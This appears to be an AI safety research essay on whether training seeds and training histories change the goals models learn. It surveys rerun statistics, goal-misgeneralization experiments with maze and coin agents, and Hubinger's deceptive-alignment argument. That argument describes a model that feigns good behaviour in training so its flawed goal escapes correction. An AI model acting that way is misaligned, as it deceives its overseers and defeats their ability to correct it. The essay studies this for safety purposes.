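Suppose a researcher compares the original model with four fine-tuning reruns and finds that the original is farther from every rerun than any two reruns are from each other. If fine-tuning changed nothing beyond the usual difference between runs, the five models would be interchangeable, and the chance of the original being the odd one out would be at most 1 in 5. With k reruns the limit is 1/(k + 1), so reaching the usual 5% standard takes at least 19 reruns.

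Comparing two training methods requires fewer runs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four models on example outputs and four with direct preference optimization, for 29 steps each. Every model in the first group ended farther from the original model than every model in the second. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of those put the four largest distances in the same group. If the method made no difference, such a complete separation would occur at most once in 35 times.

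Chen and colleagues withdrew a claim that the change caused by preference optimization grows with longer training. At first it appeared to, as 0, 2 and then 4 of the four models stood out from their reruns. But the researchers had processed the original model on a different type of GPU from most of the fine-tuned ones, and when they used the same type throughout, the counts were 3, 1 and 3. A small amount of GRPO training made the model better at its task but produced no change that stood out from its reruns. The researchers treat this as a failure to detect a change, since their method could miss one that all the runs shared.

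Some supposed effects of training were present before it. In the original model, 1% of the active features in the later layer already received 42.7% of the total connection strength. A researcher who looked only at the model after reinforcement learning might have credited this concentration to the training. A reproducible change in these connections is also not enough to show that a mechanism changed. Chen and colleagues disabled the affected features and found that they mattered for the model's predictions, but whether they mattered more after fine-tuning depended on how many connections the test included.

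## What follows for the stability of learned objectives?

A system's goal guides its behavior in situations that nobody tested. If a company trains an AI system twice and the two versions only phrase their answers differently, this matters little. But if one version learns to help its users and the other learns to look helpful, ordinary tests may not reveal the difference. Researchers disagree about whether a change as small as a new random seed could lead to such different goals.

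### Two positions on path dependence

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) discusses a model that behaves well during training only to keep training from changing its goal. A sincerely well-behaved model would act the same way in training, so which one a developer gets depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

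Hubinger describes two possibilities. Under high path dependence, separate runs can end in very different models, and predicting the result means following training step by step. He cites the 100 copies of BERT and the large differences between seeds in reinforcement learning as evidence. Under low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. Here he cites grokking, the late switch to an exact method on arithmetic tasks, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and random sampling favor the same functions. He leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" but thought both were plausible, with many cases in between.

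Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, worked out what each position would mean for developers and stayed mostly agnostic about which is right.

| Situation | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories use similar recipes | Their models may learn different goals unless they copy each other's procedure closely | Their models probably learn the same goal |
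| Engineers check a half-trained model | The result probably still holds at the end | Later training may overwrite what they found |
| Engineers intervene early | The effect may last | The effect probably fades |
| A researcher predicts the outcome | The researcher has to work out what the model learns first | The researcher can compare finished solutions, for example by how simple they are |

Neither position is good news in itself. If a recipe produces a bad goal in half its runs, a developer who can detect the bad goal needs two training runs on average to get a good model. If the recipe produces the bad goal in every run, retraining never helps, and every laboratory with a similar recipe has the same problem. But researchers could discover the problem once and fix it for everyone.

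The table also combines two kinds of consistency, between runs and over the course of one run. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that a recipe with more of one has less of the other, but they have no proof. Hubinger acknowledges that both could be high. If every run settled early into the same region, researchers could predict the finished model from a half-trained one, and the result of one run from another.

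### When the order of learning decides the goal

Hubinger's case for worrying about deceptive models under high path dependence turns on the order in which a model learns two things. He assumes that training is demanding enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Early on, the model picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal, called proxies, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always on the right. Its proxies then improve, and so does its knowledge of the world, which eventually includes the fact that it is in training. Hubinger considers three outcomes:

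- The proxies become exact before the model understands its training. It then has the intended goal, and deception would not improve its performance.
- The model understands its training first, and gradient descent replaces the proxies with a reference to whatever the trainers want.
- The model understands its training first but keeps a flawed goal, and does what the trainers want so that training will not change it.

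He thinks exact proxies are unlikely to come first. Improving either the proxies or the model's knowledge brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve both together, with most of the early gains coming from learning about the world. A reference to the trainers' wishes is also hard to get right. He compares it to a duckling's rule that the first thing it sees is its mother, which fails if a person raised the duckling.

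In this argument, the order of learning determines the goal, but that does not imply that reruns differ. If a model understands its training around step 10,000, its proxies become exact around step 20,000, and the timing of each event varies by about 500 steps between runs, the order is the same in practically every run. If the proxies became exact around step 10,200 instead, chance would reverse the order in nearly 40% of runs. A seed can affect the goal in this way only when the two events are close together relative to how much their timing varies. Hubinger bases the sequence on reasoning about plausible routes, not on an experiment.

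### From diverging weights to different goals

The argument that microscopic differences make goals unstable has five steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

1. A tiny difference makes the weights of two runs diverge. Many experiments on image classifiers and language models support this, although a linear model or a low enough learning rate prevents it.
2. The two networks then compute different functions. Their answers show this, since two ResNet-14s disagree on about a tenth of test photographs.
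3. Some of the differences are systematic, so that one network follows a rule that the other doesn't. This happens when the training data leave the choice of rule open, as with the BERT copies. It mostly fails for well-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose errors look like independent coin tosses.
4. The different rules amount to different goals. Experiments on small agents in mazes support this, but most of the evidence from language models concerns something else.
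5. The same thing happens in large models trained with current methods. Nobody has repeated such training often enough to find out.

The argument most often fails when it moves from rules to goals. The one-billion-weight models of Chang and colleagues failed on different jailbreaks after separate pretraining runs, but models with the same objective may still be fooled by different prompts. A single refusal is even weaker evidence of a model's objective. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Larsen in which random word choice alone reversed a model's decision to refuse on about a quarter of prompts, on average. The changes in political answers between seeds in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* come closer to a difference in values, but a model that agrees with a statement doesn't necessarily act on it.

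Behavior is better evidence of a goal when it is competent and heads for the same result from many starting points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a test by comparing how probable a path is under two explanations. In one, an agent is trying to reach a particular square of a grid. In the other, a simple device chooses each move based only on what is directly in front of it. They tried the test on four kinds of path generated by fixed rules rather than by trained agents. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more probable.

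| Path | Goal-seeking agent | Simple device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | over 99.9% |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Wanders when the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |

The numbers are negative logarithms, so for the path to the old position the agent explanation is about e¹⁵·⁹, or 8 million, times as probable as the device explanation. The test separates an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill, and it can estimate which goal the agent is pursuing. Applied to two runs of one recipe, it could show that both are competent but pursue different goals. But it requires a list of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues note that the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

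### Did repeated runs learn the same goal?

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained their best-known agent on a game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how models draw wrong general lessons from training data.

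Even a single agent did not have one clear goal. One part of its network chose moves and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the first part kept choosing to move right, and the agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to have learned to seek the color rather than the shape. Langosco and colleagues say the behavior in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, but they do not report results for each run.

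Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) made that comparison in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that when the original game shrank its images for the agent, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, which weakens the 89% result. They built a simpler maze that kept both objects visible at all times and cut a training run from about 40 hours on a GPU to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 mazes.

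Most of the agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents remained skilled in both tests. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took about 96. An evaluator who tested the agents only with the red line would have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

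Agents trained to find a yellow line can learn different targets because a yellow pixel is bright in both the red and green channels of an image, and an agent can use either one. An agent that relies on the green channel would also treat a green line as a target, while one that relies on the red channel would not. Both strategies earn full reward in training, and the seed seems to determine which one an agent learns. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference.

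The channel explanation is incomplete. Agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in their choices between a red line and a yellow gem (R² = 0.56). Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel was useful. The researchers expected them all to behave alike, but about half preferred a yellow line and the rest preferred a red gem.

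Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one of them was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers searched 11 tests for oddities, so it isn't surprising that they found an agent that was unique in some way. But this agent's preference was strong across 1,000 mazes, so it wasn't a fluke of testing.

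These are the clearest results showing that a seed can change what a competent agent pursues. But the seed set the training mazes as well as the starting weights, so the experiment doesn't show that one rounding error would be enough. The agents are also tiny, and their goals may be little more than a way of spotting an object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the maze may be too simple for agents to learn a meaningful idea of shape.

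A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), examines why training fails to rule out a wrong goal. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal there at the expense of the true one. Suppose the total reward in each level runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but their theorem shows only that such an agent is possible, not how many runs would produce one.

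In their experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough. They also tried methods that repeat the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, since a mouse with the wrong goal does badly where the cheese has moved. These methods worked in the corner maze at 1%, but they failed in some cases at lower shares and when their estimates of the achievable reward were poor.

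They report averages over several seeds, which can't show whether each run learned the same goal. Four mice that always find the cheese and four that never do have the same average as eight that find it half the time. Their published maps of which cheese positions an agent can handle come from the first of eight seeds.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the training history instead of the seed. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 learned two goals in sequence. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 new combinations, with 100 trials for each.

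The agents chose consistently between objects, although nothing in training required it. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences significantly. Shape generally mattered more than color, but the opposite was true of the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line. The cue that training favors therefore depends on the details of the task.

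Because each training history produced only one agent, we can't tell from the 108 agents how much a new seed would have changed their preferences. But Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, and they report that it predicts well even for types of history it had not seen. It could not do so if chance determined most of the preferences. In these mazes, an agent's goal seems to depend heavily on the training history the researchers chose and only partly on chance.

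### Random variation and deliberate change

Rerunning training with a new seed measures how much results vary by chance, but not how much they would change if someone altered the training recipe, and the two can be very different. One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* thought that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because results are so easy to replicate. Another replied that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts could lead to the same result while a simple intervention reliably led to a different one.

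The reply gave the example of a small network trained to separate two classes of points. The network learned one boundary between the classes when training penalized large weights and another when it didn't. When the penalty applied only for about the first 100 steps, the network ended with a third boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 more steps. The early penalty had a lasting effect that random starting weights might almost never produce.

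An outcome can be practically impossible by chance but easy to produce deliberately. Fifty fair coins all land heads about once in 10¹⁵ throws, but anyone can turn them all to heads by hand in a minute. Random starts are like the throws, and a change to the training recipe is like a hand that pushes every coin the same way. The commenter who had doubted path dependence agreed that an intervention could probably produce such an outcome, but would not call it path dependence, since the path hardly matters across ordinary random starts.

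The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects what a developer can conclude from reruns. If 1,000 runs of a recipe all learn the same goal, the next run will probably learn it too. A competitor's model may not, even if the recipes look alike, because laboratories differ in their data, code and order of training stages, and these differences aren't random. Hebbar and Hubinger therefore list variation across seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the setup as separate properties. They also suspect that small changes in procedure affect alignment more than capabilities. If so, two models could be equally capable but have different goals.

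Sensitivity to training choices is also little evidence of sensitivity to seeds. Brown and Young's order effect is one example of sensitivity to choices, and the earlier finding that the order of two blocks of text changes how well refusals last is another. The order effect could even help developers, who can pick the order. Another commenter recommended asking how path-dependent a particular training process is, rather than whether machine learning as a whole is, and treating path dependence as something engineers can change. Yet another expected most safety-relevant path dependence in future systems to come from feedback loops like the one in reinforcement learning.

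### One checkpoint is one sample

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behavior may hold for one checkpoint but fail after retraining with a different seed. The same caution applies to claims that a training method produces safe goals, because testing one model on many prompts still tests only one sample of what the method produces.

Suppose a laboratory trains 20 models with the same recipe and different seeds, tests them all and finds no bad outcome. If each run has a probability p of a bad outcome, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

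p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So if all 20 runs give good results, the recipe could still fail in up to about 14% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. The next table gives this limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all good | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. The true rate may be lower, or even zero. A developer may have other reasons to expect a low rate, such as training data that rule out the likely proxies, but the 20 runs alone don't justify that expectation.

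The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a bad goal. If it detects one only half the time, the limit for 20 runs doubles to about 28%. If the test includes no situations where good and bad goals lead to different behavior, even 300 runs provide no evidence about the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents looked nearly uniform or clearly split depending on the color of one line, so the choice of test can matter more than the number of runs.

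The runs must also be independent. Twenty assistants built from the same pretrained model provide 20 samples of post-training but only one of pretraining, so a laboratory that wants to learn about the whole training process has to repeat the pretraining too.

Rare outcomes are even harder to detect. One agent in 512 preferred the white gem. If that is the true rate, 20 runs would include no such agent 96% of the time, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The rate is also very uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with anything from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

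A developer who will deploy one model and never retrain it gains more from testing that model further than from measuring how often its training recipe fails. The failure rate matters more when a laboratory releases new versions, or when others copy a method because it worked once.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider hundreds of reruns infeasible for frontier models, but partial runs might take less compute. If goals settled within the first 5% of training, 20 partial runs would take as much compute as one full run. Hebbar and Hubinger raise this possibility with the example of an agent that learns the wrong proxy in half its runs, and ask whether pausing early would reveal which version is coming. The BERT copies give some support for this, since their strategies were often predictable before the end of fine-tuning, but they are classifiers, not agents. Early pausing would fail if late changes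 replaced earlier structure. An engineer could check for this on a small model by finishing a few of the partial runs and comparing each one's final goal with the goal it seemed to have at the pause.
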